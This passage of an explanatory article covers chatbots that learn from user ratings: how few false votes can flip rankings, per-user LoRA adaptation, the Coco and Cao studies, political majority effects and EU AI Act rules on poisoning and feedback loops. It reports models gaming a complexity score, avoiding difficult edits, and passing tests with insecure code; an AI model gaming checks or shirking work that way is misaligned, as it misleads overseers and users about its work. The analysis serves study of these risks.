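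When two models score almost the same, an attacker also needs few votes to change which one wins. Suppose each model receives 100,000 votes, with 70.0% thumbs-up for the first and 70.2% for the second. An attacker could put the first model ahead with only 672 extra thumbs-up votes, if they could get assigned to it often enough. But a gap this small could be due to chance even without an attacker, so the company should use other tests to choose between the models.

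**Adaptation confined to one user** removes the influence of strangers almost completely. One way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the shared weights unchanged and trains a small addition for each person:

*W*_user = *W* + *BA*.

Here *W* is a table of shared weights, and *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables that belong to the user. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The user's feedback changes only *B* and *A*, and the company can delete them without affecting anyone else.

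Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tested this idea with Coco, an assistant that watches a person's screen and decides when to offer help. Coco treats accepted offers as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative. The part that decides when to offer help learns either through LoRA or by revising its written instructions. It can run on the user's machine, but this requires an expensive graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, or a small AI computer. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's score for offering help at the right moments rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten people are too few to show how well it would work for others.

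Shao and colleagues also anticipated that an assistant that learns only from accepted and rejected offers might stop making offers, much as Composer avoided difficult edits. Coco therefore looks back for moments when the user repeated the same action, got stuck or asked an AI for help, and treats its earlier silence as a possible mistake.

In some personalized systems, one user's feedback can still affect other users. Cao and colleagues give each user an *embedding*, a set of numbers that the model receives before the user's message. When a user comments on an answer, training adjusts that user's embedding to capture their preferences. The same round of training also uses people's ratings to adjust the weights that all users share. When users give no rating, the model predicts one and learns from that instead. If false ratings distort its predictions, the error could spread to conversations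 nobody rated.

They tested their method on 256 simulated users who each rated between a quarter and three quarters of the answers. When users rated a quarter of the answers, the combined score for completeness and personalization rose from 2.36 out of 10 for the original model to 4.58. Adding a written summary of the user's preferences to the prompt achieved more than half of that gain, raising the score to 3.57, without training the shared weights.

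With personal adaptation, one person's correction of a false claim about a medicine doesn't help anyone else, and someone who rewards encouragement to take drugs may get more of it. Jackson and colleagues are considering an intermediate form, with versions of Composer for particular organizations. Feedback could then affect the chatbot's behavior for coworkers who share the same coding habits but not for the public, as long as the company kept the versions separate.

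### Why code is different from advice and politics

A company can run code. If users like a suggestion but the program fails its tests, the company can reject the example before training. A reward such as

reward = test result × user rating,

where the test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, gives a popular but broken program nothing. Cao and colleagues use a similar product, with a check for whether the answer is complete in place of the test. Completeness is not truth, however, and a complete answer about wags can still be false.

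Tests don't make code safe from manipulation, either. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. The insecure programs in Hillel's experiment could pass ordinary tests, because skipping a security check causes no visible error until someone exploits it. Live feedback is safest where tests cover what matters, which is true of only some code.

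Advice is harder to check because its results come late and depend on many things besides the chatbot's answer. If someone ends a relationship after talking to a chatbot, nobody can know what would have happened with different advice. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it would treat this use with great care.

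On many political questions, people also disagree about what a good answer would be. Suppose 60% of users support a policy and 40% oppose it. A balanced answer gets a thumbs-up from 55% of both groups. An answer that takes a side gets one from 80% of the people who agree with it and 20% of those who don't. If everyone votes, supporting the policy earns

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%,

slightly more than the balanced answer. Training would favor taking the majority's side.

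If opponents organize and vote three times as often as supporters, they cast two thirds of the votes, and an answer opposing the policy earns 60%. The chatbot then takes the minority's side, even though nobody lied or used a fake account. Collecting more votes can't solve this, because the result depends on who votes and on whether the company thinks a chatbot should take sides.

### What the EU AI Act requires

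The European Union's AI Act covers continued learning and data poisoning in the same article. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, if a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developers must do what they can to prevent its biased answers from distorting what it learns later. The Act calls this a *feedback loop*. For example, a recruiting system might favor graduates of one university, managers might then hire more of them, and training on those decisions could reinforce the system's bias.

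Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Coordinated false votes seem to be a form of data poisoning, but it is less clear whether someone who presses a thumbs button the company provided counts as an unauthorized third party.

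Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish the two duties by cause. The rule on poisoning concerns deliberate attacks, while the rule on feedback loops applies specifically to systems that learn online. Developers of other high-risk systems may still have to deal with feedback loops under the article's general requirement of consistent performance, so a company probably can't avoid this duty just by training in batches.

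These rules cover only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not one merely because many people use it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), whose members include Microsoft and Apple, gives the example of a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on a general chatbot. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties. It is less clear how the rules apply when personnel staff merely use a general assistant to summarize or compare applications. ChatGPT's answers about wags and Cursor's code suggestions would normally fall outside Article 15.

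A high-risk system needs a formal assessment before release and a new one for any substantial modification. A system that changes every five hours could hardly go through this each time. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes through continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. A provider can't know in advance what users will teach a model, but it might be able to define limits and tests that every update must satisfy. CERRE also raises the case of a recruiting tool whose supplier replaces the underlying general model with a newer version. Whether the replacement requires a new assessment depends partly on whether the original one covered such updates.

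None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amended text doesn't specify whether months of learning from users could count as a significant design change.

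Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, which do not include Article 15. These obligations have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.
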